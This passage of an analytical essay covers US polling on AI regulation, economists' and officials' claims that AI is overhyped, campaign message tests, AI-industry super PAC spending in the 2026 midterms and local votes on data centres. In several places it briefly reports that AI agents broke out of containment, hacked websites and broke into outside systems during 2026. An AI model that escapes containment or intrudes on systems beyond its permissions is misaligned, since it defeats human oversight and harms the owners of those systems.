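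Even if the whole relationship were causal, lowering optimists' expectations would have a limited effect because there are so few of them. If a campaign convinced all of them that AI would do as much harm as good, and they adopted the views of people who already think so, national support for more regulation would rise by about 2 points. Support would rise by 14 points among the 7 percent of Americans who are very positive and by 10 points among the 11 percent who are somewhat positive. Persuading everyone with mixed expectations to become somewhat negative would add about 7 points nationally, because they are a third of the public.

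The optimistic group is larger when the question lacks the middle option that Annenberg offered. In an NBC News poll without that option, which The Washington Times (2026) reported in March, 34 percent of voters said AI's benefits outweighed its costs and 57 percent said the opposite.

An argument about growth would also address only part of people's optimism about AI. In Annenberg's survey, 19 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on the economy, while 57 percent expected a positive effect on medical research. When Navigator asked people to pick the two things about AI that made them most hopeful, 50 percent chose health and science, the most popular answer, and 36 percent chose the economy. Refuting growth forecasts could therefore leave many people's hopes for AI unchanged.

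The table also doesn't separate people who fear a powerful AI from people who expect a shoddy one, since both could foresee a negative impact. In the experiments with randomly assigned messages, support for regulation changed much less than opinions of the technology did.

Changes over time also don't establish whether pessimism about AI increases support for regulation. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and cities in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 percent, and the share who expected AI's overall impact up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 percent. ChatGPT and the news coverage around it could have caused both increases. Officials might also have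 become more willing to regulate simply because AI had become a real product that their constituents were using.

Support for regulation rose most among Republican officials, from 43 to 68 percent, while among Democrats it rose from 75 to 84 percent. The two parties mostly agreed about AI's likely risks and benefits, but Democrats still wanted more regulation than Republicans did.

No later survey of officials seems to repeat these questions, so it is hard to tell whether politicians' views have changed along with the public's since 2023. Local officials also have no vote on federal rules for advanced AI.

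More recently, American voters' opinions of AI have improved without any obvious fall in demand for regulation. Between September and October 2026, the share with a favourable view rose from 42 to 46 percent and the unfavourable share fell from 51 to 45, according to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026). In October, 66 percent wanted more regulation, up 6 points from December 2025. This second comparison covers a longer period, so support for regulation could have dipped slightly during September.

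### Eight questions about oversight

The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters through online volunteer panels on 10–11 June 2026 and asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways. Support ranged from 59 to 78 percent (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026).

| Oversight option | Alternative | Support | Alternative or opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory safety and security standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% |
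| Compulsory safety testing before release | Oppose | 71% | 13% |
| Focus on safety review | Focus on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs | Light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% |
| Required review | Voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Formal review before release | Oppose | 65% | 19% |
| Government-led standards | Company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
| National-security testing by the government | Oppose | 59% | 23% |

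The 19-point range reflects differences in the policies as well as the wording, but the wording certainly helped the option at the top. The institute says its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", yet the full text in *AI Toplines* (2026) gives no argument for having no regulation. Respondents were told that the standards would stop AI from helping to create bioweapons or evading human control, and that without regulation all responsibility for illegal activity would fall on users. The question at the bottom of the table includes the objection that testing could give the government too much influence over companies and slow American AI development, but it doesn't mention lost growth or higher prices, the costs that reduced support in Kuo and Gallego's experiment. Mentioning those costs might have produced a figure below 59 percent.

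The sponsor has an interest in the answer. The institute describes its research as independent, but its press release *New Polling*, on an earlier survey, quotes Mark Beall, president of government affairs at the AI Policy Network, who says "our polling" shows why "we need AI legislation now". Navigator and USC found majorities of a similar size with different questions, but the sponsor's interest is still a reason to quote the range and not only the 78 percent.

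Wording can also change which groups look most cautious. In one Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred careful AI development over rapid development aimed at staying ahead of countries like China, and voters under 30 were more cautious than those over 65. In the Fox poll that asked voters to choose between protecting the public and promoting innovation, the older group was more cautious, with 88 percent choosing protection compared with 66 percent of the younger group. The mention of China may explain the difference, since older voters may care more about rivalry between countries than about innovation.

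### Support for rules does not carry over to a pause

The AI Policy Institute also asked about a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than existing ones. The ban, in effect a pause, would last until research proved that such systems would be safe. Respondents preferred it to no regulation by 63 percent to 17 percent, but preferred compulsory safety standards to the ban by 66 percent to 21 percent.

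In the same survey, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it. Taken literally, this is also a kind of pause, though only for smarter-than-human systems. But respondents only had to agree or disagree with a statement that mentioned no drawbacks and offered no other way to achieve the same safety, and people tend to agree with survey statements that sound reasonable. An advocate could truthfully cite 82, 63 or 21 percent from this one poll as support for holding back advanced AI.

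Voters outside the 21 percent do not necessarily oppose a pause. If 63 percent prefer a ban to no regulation and 66 percent prefer standards to a ban, at least 29 percent of voters must hold both preferences. These voters want standards most, a ban next and no regulation least. They may well support a pause if they come to believe that Congress will never pass effective standards, and stop supporting it once such standards look likely.

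The institute found the same pattern with data centres. Support for a local ban was 57 percent when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, and 38 percent when the alternative came with safeguards and job protections. In Whittaker's survey, 65 percent of voters supported pausing data-centre construction until AI regulations were ready, but the idea ranked among the three least popular policies on the list. Support for stopping construction also does not necessarily mean support for stopping research on more capable models, since people may object to data centres because of water use or electricity bills.

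Widespread fear of AI is not enough to make a pause the public's first choice. In late September 2026, 73 percent of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Someone can be afraid of AI and still expect standards to be enough. Similarly, the 64 percent who think AI is developing too fast may want it to slow down but not stop. The institute's comparison of a ban with standards dates from June, before most of the news about that summer's AI incidents, so the share who preferred a ban, then 21 percent, may have grown since.

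## The claim that AI is overhyped, and what people conclude from it

No experiment has tested how people's views on policy change when they hear that AI's benefits are exaggerated, and the surveys have no questions about it. But economists, campaigners and officials have made the claim in public for years and have drawn opposite conclusions about regulation from it. Their arguments show what else a person must believe for the claim to be a reason for or against regulation, but not how the wider public would react to it.

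### One estimate and two policies

Daron Acemoglu, whose growth forecast is among the lowest, explained what he concludes from it in *Don't believe the AI hype*, a 2024 column in The Manila Times. He lowered his estimate of the ten-year productivity gain from 0.66 to 0.53 percent because about a quarter of the tasks that AI could take over, such as diagnosing health problems, have no clear measure of success and are therefore harder for it to learn.

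His argument about regulation has three steps:

1. Some people say governments need not worry about regulating AI because it will make everyone richer.
2. AI will add only 1 to 1.5 percent to GDP in ten years, and owners of capital will gain more from it than workers.
3. The promise of prosperity is therefore no reason to leave AI alone.

The claim that AI is overhyped removes an objection to regulation but doesn't supply a reason for it. Acemoglu's reason is that the industry is building the wrong kind of AI. He thinks companies concentrate on automating work and making money from data, when they could build tools that give electricians, nurses and teachers better information. In *Markets have overestimated AI-driven productivity gains, says MIT economist*, Acemoglu (2024) added that hype makes the problem worse, because executives who feel they must invest will automate things they shouldn't.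 These arguments support steering AI towards better uses, but they give little support to a pause or to safety tests for the most advanced models.

Jason Riley, a Wall Street Journal columnist, uses Acemoglu's figures to argue the other way. In *The Biggest AI Risk Is Foolish, Fear-Driven Policies*, he cites the estimates that AI will profitably automate about 5 percent of tasks and add roughly 1 percent to the economy. According to the column's summary, AI "doesn't justify radical redistribution or draconian regulations".

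Riley assumes that only a large disruption could justify a large intervention, while Acemoglu assumes that only a large public benefit could justify a hands-off policy. A low estimate of AI's economic effects supports both positions because it weakens both the fear of mass unemployment and the promise of prosperity. Acemoglu more or less accepts that it weakens the fear. In a June 2026 interview, Lichtenberg's *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (2026), he said that countries where 30 or 40 percent of new graduates could not find jobs have had revolutions. If AI proves less useful than its makers promise, that danger is smaller, which weakens one reason for governments to act.

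### The danger as a financial bubble

Matthew Scherer of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, thinks AI will cause an economic crisis because it won't earn back what investors have put in. In *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, published by the Law and Political Economy Project in 2026, he argues that language models produce plausible text without regard to truth, that their errors are permanent, and that companies therefore get little from them. He expects big technology companies to spend $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, with a growing share of the money borrowed. The eight most valuable American companies, all heavily exposed to AI, make up nearly 40 percent of the S&P 500 share index. Scherer warns that the revenue won't be there when the loans fall due, and that the resulting crash would cost millions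 of people their jobs.

The financial half of this argument is stronger than the technical half because it doesn't depend on chatbots being useless. Scherer points out that many of the loans mature within a few years, so a crash becomes more likely if AI transforms the economy more slowly than lenders expect.

His argument favours regulation, but mostly of finance. He complains that private lenders are largely unregulated and that the Trump administration removed rules protecting workers' retirement accounts from private fund managers. He wants policymakers to keep confronting the harm AI companies already do, but he proposes no specific rules for AI. He considers fears of extinction and of mass automation equally speculative. A reader who fully agreed with him might want tighter lending rules and see no point in testing models for dangerous abilities.

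Scherer also rejects the hype for a tactical reason, arguing that politicians who accept that a transformation is imminent end up debating on the industry's terms. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* similarly argues that the promise that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive soon is "tilting the scales" in many debates about AI. This is plausible where a government is deciding whether to subsidise data centres or to exempt companies from ordinary rules so that they can win a race.

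However, Scherer's main example of a politician taken in by the hype, Bernie Sanders, is an awkward choice. Scherer criticises him for taking superintelligence seriously and for warning that AI could replace up to 97 million jobs, a figure Sanders' staff got by putting questions to ChatGPT. Sanders later proposed to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development, neither of which is the industry's preferred policy. If Scherer had persuaded him that AI was mostly hype, Sanders would have had less reason to propose either.

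### If neither utopia nor extinction is coming

The free-market Manhattan Institute, where Riley is a fellow, also publishes City Journal, which has argued against regulation from a more general version of the claim. It was responding to *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems may wipe out humanity in 2030. The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Every major research field eventually reaches diminishing returns, and AI already shows signs of slowing down.
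2. Predictions of an AI utopia and of human extinction are therefore both exaggerated.
3. The rules that safety campaigners want, such as licences for developers and limits on computing power, depend on the prediction of extinction.
4. Such rules are expensive and protect large companies from new competitors.
5. Governments should therefore not adopt them.

This is the closest published match to the earlier invented example, in which a person who thinks AI is weaker also supports regulation less. The third step, which turns the claim about hype into a case against rules, is doubtful. A government might license developers because it worries about hackers and fraudsters using today's models, and that worry would remain even if AI progress stopped.

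The evidence for the fourth step is also thin. City Journal cites an estimate by Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute that businesses spend between $4 billion and $177 billion complying with existing AI regulation. The upper figure is about 44 times the lower one, and neither includes the measures City Journal opposes.

### Slow effects from a powerful technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, oppose drastic limits on AI but expect it to transform the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and expect the change to take decades, because companies must first turn new models into useful products and customers must then reorganise their work around them. Electric power hardly showed up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years, because factory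 owners had to redesign whole buildings before they gained much from it.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benefits and harms arise when people use AI, not when developers build it. Since use spreads slowly, they say, governments have time to respond and need not restrict development. They believe that licensing developers and banning freely downloadable models would do damage by concentrating AI in a few companies, so that a flaw in one model could expose everybody who relies on it. They also hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject.

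They still favour plenty of other regulation. They want developers of high-stakes systems to disclose more, and they support compulsory incident reporting and legal protection for whistleblowers. They chose these policies partly because the policies would help even if AI turned out to be far more dangerous than they expect. A legal scholar writing in Jotwell, a journal of scholarly reviews, reads them as opposing only aggressive safety laws, not laws on deepfakes, lost jobs or environmental damage.

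Others have used the slogan that AI is a normal technology to argue for more government intervention than its originators want. Ali, in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, argues that if AI is normal, governments should treat its suppliers as they treated the railways. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about two-thirds of cloud computing, so he proposes rules to stop them favouring some customers over others and, if necessary, splitting up their businesses.

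When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay surged, which they found strange. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that neither one poor release nor a breakthrough the next day should change whether anyone accepts their view. They added that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, so a reader can accept one and reject the other.

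The journalist Derek Thompson agrees that AI will change the labour market slowly, but he thinks its risks in cybersecurity and biology justify extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies may release. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026. They acknowledge that attackers don't have to wait for slow-moving organisations to adopt AI. But they argue that defenders can use the same tools, and that restrictions would buy little time because freely available models trail the best closed ones by only months. Neither argument depends on economic growth. Low growth from AI is not evidence that hackers are slow to change, though it may be good evidence that hospitals and law firms are.

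### What officials have said

On 9 August 2025, two days after the release of GPT-5, David Sacks, then the White House special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X, "The Doomer narratives were wrong." The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted the full post with approval in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025). Sacks said the doomers had predicted that one AI model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and become a superintelligence. Instead, he argued, five American companies kept overtaking one another with models of similar ability. He added that people still had to give those models their goals and check their work, so "apocalyptic predictions of job loss are as overhyped as AGI itself".

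Sacks praised "strong improvement" in the models and allowed that the situation could change. His conclusion also depends on the assumption that AI is dangerous only if one system pulls far ahead, which he did not defend. Five evenly matched companies could each build something they cannot control, and competition might make them less careful.

Sriram Krishnan, another White House official, went further and called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong", according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* (2025). Mowshowitz objects that "imminent" is ambiguous. He considers Krishnan's claim reasonable if it meant within a year, but says officials were using it to make policy as if AGI were decades away. The same ambiguity affects the argument of Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, who wrote in the New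 York Times that GPT-5's failings were a reason to rethink government policies. Marcus himself estimates that AGI is roughly 8 to 15 years away, which is soon enough to justify a good deal of preparation.

It is harder to show that such statements changed any policy. Mowshowitz warned in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* that the botched release could mislead decision-makers in Washington, but that was a prediction. The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), more than two weeks before Sacks's post, so he was defending a policy the administration already had.

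Sacks continued to oppose new safety rules in his later statements, but his emphasis moved from failed predictions to China, bureaucracy and panic. In January 2026 he warned that pessimism about AI could cost America its race with China (Fortune, 2026). In August he accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). In September, after a summer of incidents involving AI agents, he told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He may sincerely hold all these reasons, and his 2025 post already mentioned the race. But if his opposition had depended on the claim that AI is overhyped, it should have weakened as the evidence for that claim did.

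The White House economists argue against regulation because they expect AI's gains to be large. Officials in one administration have used both high and low expectations of AI to support the same policy.

City Journal cites Democrats on the House science committee, who said that the rules in SB 1047, a California safety bill for the largest AI models, were "without a sound evidentiary basis". It presents this and Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of the bill as signs that politicians are seeing through exaggerated claims. The Democrats' phrase concerns evidence of danger, not AI's profits or its effect on growth, and members of Congress had no vote on a state bill. Newsom gave other reasons in his veto message. He objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, but he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe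 before acting. The example is therefore weak evidence that claims of hype influenced these politicians.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe more directly how doubt can create opposition. In their experience, many of the scholars who opposed SB 1047 did so because they found its justification unconvincing and thought the government was exceeding its authority. This account comes from two participants in the debate and concerns academics. No legislator seems to have said publicly that doubts about AI's abilities or profits led them to drop a bill.

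### How the claim has fared in 2026

Recent results contradict the claim that AI progress is slowing. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in ten days of November 2026, AI systems helped produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years, and proofs of major results in complexity theory. City Journal had argued that the remaining problems were getting harder faster than the tools were improving.

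Some sceptics have responded by naming a new milestone. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most conservative colleagues in computer science would have agreed that it was time to panic if AI agents broke out of containment, hacked websites and solved the most famous problems in mathematics. He writes that these things have now happened, and he has little patience with people who once called them impossible and now say that nobody ever doubted them.

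The economic claim has held up better. In 2026, Thompson read the data as showing average growth, unemployment below 5 percent, and rising employment and pay even in jobs that had looked vulnerable. In June, Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by 0.55 percent over a decade, about the same as his 2024 estimate. That may still prove too low. In figures collected by the MIT Stone Center, the most modest of Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios has productivity rising by 0.7 percent in six years, about twice Acemoglu's annual rate. The other two have it rising by 3.1 and 13.4 percent.

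AI can do so much in mathematics and still add little to GDP partly because a computer can check a proof but not most other work. An AI system can therefore make many mistakes on a proof and still finish with a correct result, which weakens Scherer's claim that linking language models to other software only multiplies their errors. But nothing comparable can check a diagnosis or financial advice, which is why Acemoglu expects smaller gains from such tasks.

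A person can therefore still reasonably say that AI's economic benefits are exaggerated, but can no longer cite slow progress as evidence. City Journal's and Krishnan's arguments against safety rules depended on progress being slow, while Acemoglu's argument for steering AI did not.

Acemoglu now seems to want tighter control of AI than he did in 2024. In June 2026 he called for global governance of AI, including shared safety rules with China. By October, after AI agents had broken into outside systems, he said that current models have "impressive capabilities" but may amount to "distorted intelligence", brittle systems that pursue badly specified goals. Joshua Gans, also an economist, describes Acemoglu's remedy in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026) as walls that would confine AI to safe uses, much as laboratories confine dangerous germs. Gans objects that this would stop most experimentation,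 and that a system can be both distorted and superintelligent. Acemoglu doubts superintelligence but still fears AI, because he thinks unreliable systems become more likely to malfunction as people demand more of them.

Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their position less, and still oppose licensing. In 2025 they listed export controls on computer hardware among the policies governments should reject. But in 2026 they called American controls on chip exports "a modest intervention" about which reasonable people can disagree, though they doubted the controls would work.

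They have also qualified the theory itself. In September 2025 they said it would hold even if AI systems began to improve themselves. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a conference in July that the theory holds unless there is a sharp break with the past, and gave AI self-improvement as his example of such a break. He said he takes the possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it.

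## Campaign messages, spending and votes in 2025 and 2026

In the first five months of 2026, ahead of the US congressional elections in November, three organisations published tests of which arguments about AI win support. They were a polling firm that wanted votes for Democrats, a family-policy think tank that opposed federal attempts to override state AI laws, and a non-profit that wanted the public to understand that algorithms can be biased.

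### What the message tests found

*AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* presents online surveys that the Democratic polling firm Blue Rose Research ran between December 2025 and March 2026, but does not identify who paid for them. In March, the firm asked 2,716 people whether they trusted the statement by leaders in government and the technology industry that AI will create "economic productivity that benefits everyone", and 36 percent did while 56 percent did not. Only 26 percent trusted the same leaders' statement that AI will not cause widespread job losses.

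People may distrust the first statement because they doubt the productivity gains or because they doubt that everyone will benefit, and Blue Rose did not ask which. Either way, rebutting the promise of shared growth would tell most people something they already suspect.

Blue Rose also ran survey experiments on more than 1,000 short videos about AI and many other subjects, measuring how much each one increased support for Democrats. Videos in a category it calls AI-specific populism increased support more than those on other topics. In its example script, a speaker warns that AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years and that corporations plan to keep all the profits. The speaker promises a new job to anyone AI displaces, with income protected up to $250,000, guaranteed health care and protection against losing a home.

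The speaker in this script assumes that AI is powerful and argues about who gains from it. Viewers could have responded to the warning, the accusation against corporations or the generous offer at the end. Blue Rose measured support for a party, not for any rule on AI. The speaker's plan also would not slow AI down.

*Polling as Propaganda* is a reply from ITIF, the think tank whose president criticised Sanders and Casar's proposed ban. ITIF rightly objects that the 75 percent figure has no credible basis. Even Korinek and colleagues' most extreme scenario falls far short of it. Testing an exaggerated claim doesn't show how well an accurate one would do.

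ITIF also objects to leading questions. In one, Blue Rose asked whether the government should prioritize helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limits technology companies' profits, or helping those companies outcompete the world, even if they profit "while eliminating jobs in the US". Respondents favored helping workers by 58 percent to 20. ITIF points out that the wording assumes a conflict between workers and companies. People who think productivity raises living standards for everyone had no answer that fitted their view.

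Other parts of ITIF's criticism are weaker. It accuses Blue Rose of priming respondents with talk of a rigged economy, but the phrases it quotes come from the firm's summary for readers, and there is no sign that respondents saw them. ITIF also complains that Blue Rose buried a balanced result, in which 44 percent were optimistic about the future development of AI and 41 percent were pessimistic. It does not mention another question on the same slide, about AI's long-term impact on society, on which 18 percent were optimistic and 39 percent were pessimistic.

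In *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, with extra samples in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Michigan, Tennessee and Utah. Respondents read five real quotations from public figures in random order, without the speakers' names.

| Speaker | Statement, in brief | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | Builders of AI must cultivate moral discernment and make systems that reflect justice | 60% |
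| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI works against the working man and installs a rich and powerful elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Faster scientific progress and higher productivity will greatly improve the quality of life | 38% |
| David Sacks, White House | America must help its companies win by removing red tape and building infrastructure | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen, investor | AI may be the best thing civilisation has created, and developing it is a moral obligation | 32% |

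Altman's statement is the closest to an economic-benefit argument. Only 18 percent disagreed with it, compared with 31 percent for Andreessen's, so a promise of large gains does not seem to annoy many people. Still, fewer people agreed with it than with Hawley's attack on who will receive those gains. The Pope's statement was easier to agree with than either, because it calls for developers to be conscientious and requires nothing of the listener.

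Toscano and Stone did not measure whether reading a quotation changed anyone's view of regulation. Agreement shows that a statement fits what people already think, but not that it persuaded them.

In a randomised test in the same survey, each respondent heard that a Democratic or Republican candidate in their district held a certain position on AI, and said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Support for making AI companies liable for harm to children helped candidates of both parties. Support for limits on state AI laws hurt Republican candidates in the 17 states where Donald Trump did best in 2024, even among Trump voters.

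In the states where Trump did worst, however, Republican voters favoured Republican candidates who supported such limits. This contradicts Toscano and Stone's conclusion that there are "absolutely no pro-AI positions that are winners" for politicians. They also advise caution about people's reports of how they would change their vote. None of the candidates gave growth or competition with China as a reason, so the test measured responses to the policies, not to the arguments for them.

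FrameWorks Institute, a non-profit that advises advocacy groups on wording, published the methods and results of *Framing the Social Implications of AI* in May 2026, but it ran the three main experiments between July 2022 and March 2023, partly before the release of ChatGPT. It names no funder in its account of the methods. The 7,867 American participants read one of up to 14 short messages or none, which left only about 225 people in each group.

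Most of the messages concerned biased data and harm to poor or minority communities. A few accused corporations or the wealthy of rigging the system so that AI serves them, but none dealt with economic growth or jobs. The most effective messages raised agreement that biased AI causes harm by about 7 percent compared with the control group. In the first experiment, FrameWorks Institute researchers also asked about halting the use and development of AI until an independent ethical assessment was complete, a policy unusually close to a pause. Their appendix of numerical results covers only people's understanding of AI, not their answers about this or any other policy.

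FrameWorks' main advice is to define AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, and then to add that it isn't conscious. In focus groups and interviews, people who had expected AI to take over society seemed reassured by this description. FrameWorks welcomes the reassurance because people then start to discuss bias and human responsibility. Campaigners for a pause to prevent loss of human control would see it as a serious drawback.

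The result suggests that making AI sound more ordinary can reduce fear of catastrophe, as one would expect if people see less danger in AI they think is weak. But it comes from focus groups with 36 people and interviews with 100. FrameWorks' pilot survey of 250 people pointed the same way, but it had no comparison group because everyone read a definition. Nobody has reported whether support for regulation fell along with the fear. The reasoning behind the reassurance is also flawed, because a system does not have to be conscious to escape human control.

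### Jobs on television, and ads that left AI out

Two networks of super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections, fought over AI policy. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Its largest donors include Marc Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

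The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, the non-profit at the network's centre. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic barred its money from being used on elections.

Build American AI, a non-profit tied to Leading the Future, made the economic case to the public. In Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*, the heads of Leading the Future promised to "aggressively highlight the opportunities AI creates for workers and communities". Early online ads asked people to give their contact details to help America "beat China" and keep AI jobs at home.

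More than 500,000 people signed up, according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*. By early March, the ads had cost between $500,000 and $600,000 and had 10 to 12 million views, which is roughly one sign-up for every 20 to 25 views, at about a dollar each. This is some evidence that a message about jobs and China can prompt a small action. But some of the ads presented the group as supporting regulation, with lines such as "Congress must act now", so it is unclear what people believed they were joining.

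By autumn the group was defending data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. Donnelly and Takver (2026), in *Revealed*, found that the group bought at least $2.54 million of television advertising in Ohio, $1.5 million in Wisconsin and $1.1 million in Kansas. The narrator of one Ohio ad says that other people think of computers when they hear about data centres, but "we see something different: electricians, engineers, manufacturers". The ad credits data centres with more than $40 billion of investment and over 95,000 jobs in the state.

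Build American AI, an industry group, combined its argument about jobs with promises to protect families, communities and the environment, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*. The group praised the approach of Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, who wanted companies to pay for their own infrastructure and had paused new connections to the power grid pending an audit. Build American AI has evidently concluded that it needs to support some regulation as well as promise growth.

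In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the Leading the Future and Public First networks often did not mention AI in their ads for and against candidates. Leading the Future funded one ad praising a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement, and another praising a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees also appealed to Trump's supporters in some ads and to his opponents in others.

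Much of the AI industry's election spending therefore paid for ads that made no argument about AI. A candidate's win after such an ad would be evidence about the influence of money or of Trump, but not about whether voters believe that AI will make them richer.

### A primary with two supporters of regulation

The most expensive contest was the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. One candidate, state legislator Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan. Sledge gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million.

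Bores, Leading the Future's main target, came second. The winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same act, campaigned on AI safety and supports a moratorium on building data centres, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) explains. The result does not show that voters rejected regulation, because a voter who wanted more of it could choose either man.

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him. Calvin thinks a backlash brought Bores within a few thousand votes of winning. He may be right, but Public First spent almost twice as much to help Bores as Leading the Future spent to hurt him, and any publicity can help a little-known candidate. Calvin also has an interest in persuading other politicians that the industry's attacks are harmless.

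Results in Utah on the same day were mixed. Blake Moore, a Republican congressman, defeated a challenger who had made a huge proposed data centre a central issue. Moore had not opposed the project. He stressed that data centres were important to national security and said local communities should have a say in managing water and other resources.

### A national swing towards Democrats

Stan reports that AI super PACs on both sides spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election cycle. According to Sledge, $50.7 million had gone to primaries by late October, and only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers told him that the industry was avoiding close races because it had realised how unpopular it was. If so, the candidates it backed in November were those least at risk of losing over AI.

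The largest exception was South Carolina's Senate race. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

Graham, a Republican, might well have lost in South Carolina even if nobody had mentioned data centres, so her defeat is weak evidence that voters punished her for her association with AI. Democrats also took Senate seats from Republicans in North Carolina, Texas, Ohio, Iowa, Kansas and Maine that night. NBC projected that Democrats would hold at least 258 House seats, their most since 1993 (Friedman, 2026, *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*).

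Stan, citing Fortune's tally of the closest races, adds that most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, including those supported by Public First, which wants more regulation. If voters had mainly been reacting to AI policy, the two groups should have fared differently. Their similar results suggest that party mattered more, although the ads often didn't mention AI and many voters may not have known which candidate favoured which policy.

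Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win. Ohio looks like the best example. Democrat Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted, whom he called "the face of data centers", while Build American AI was advertising the jobs that data centres bring. But the group's Ohio ads did not endorse either candidate, and cryptocurrency companies spent about 25 times as much ($64 million) trying to stop Brown. Voters were also worried about the cost of living and angry about corruption.

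Counting wins and losses is a poor way to judge such spending, because a group can build an impressive record by supporting candidates who would have won anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's largest political spending network. A newsletter reported its success rate as 92 percent, but Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

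White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, reports that the two industries' committees lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. About $170 million of the $250 million came from cryptocurrency groups, so the losses provide little evidence about the effect of AI money, and even less about the effect of arguments for AI.

A researcher could do better by predicting each candidate's margin from the seat's past results and the national swing, then checking whether candidates backed by AI money did better than predicted. Suppose Republicans usually win a seat by 8 points and the country swings 10 points towards Democrats. The Republican candidate would be expected to lose by 2 points. If she loses by 3, only 1 point is left to be explained by her campaign, her opponent's attacks and the AI industry's spending combined.

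Candidates' margins often differ from such predictions by 5 points for reasons specific to each race. If that is the typical error, comparing 34 seats with AI money to 34 without it would often miss an effect of 2 or 3 points. The committees also chose which seats to enter, so the two groups would differ from the start. Only random assignment would remove that problem. For example, a network could mail a leaflet about AI and jobs to a random half of the households in a district, then compare turnout and opinions between the two halves.

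### Votes on data centres

Local ballot measures are cleaner evidence because voters decided on a policy instead of a candidate. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counts 41 measures on 3 November, of which 40 went against data centres. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial developments. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven.

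Some Ohio towns banned all data centres, while others banned only those using more than 25 megawatts of power. Several passed their measures with more than 70 percent of the vote, according to Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*. Ruddock counts 13 states with votes on data centres, rather than 10.

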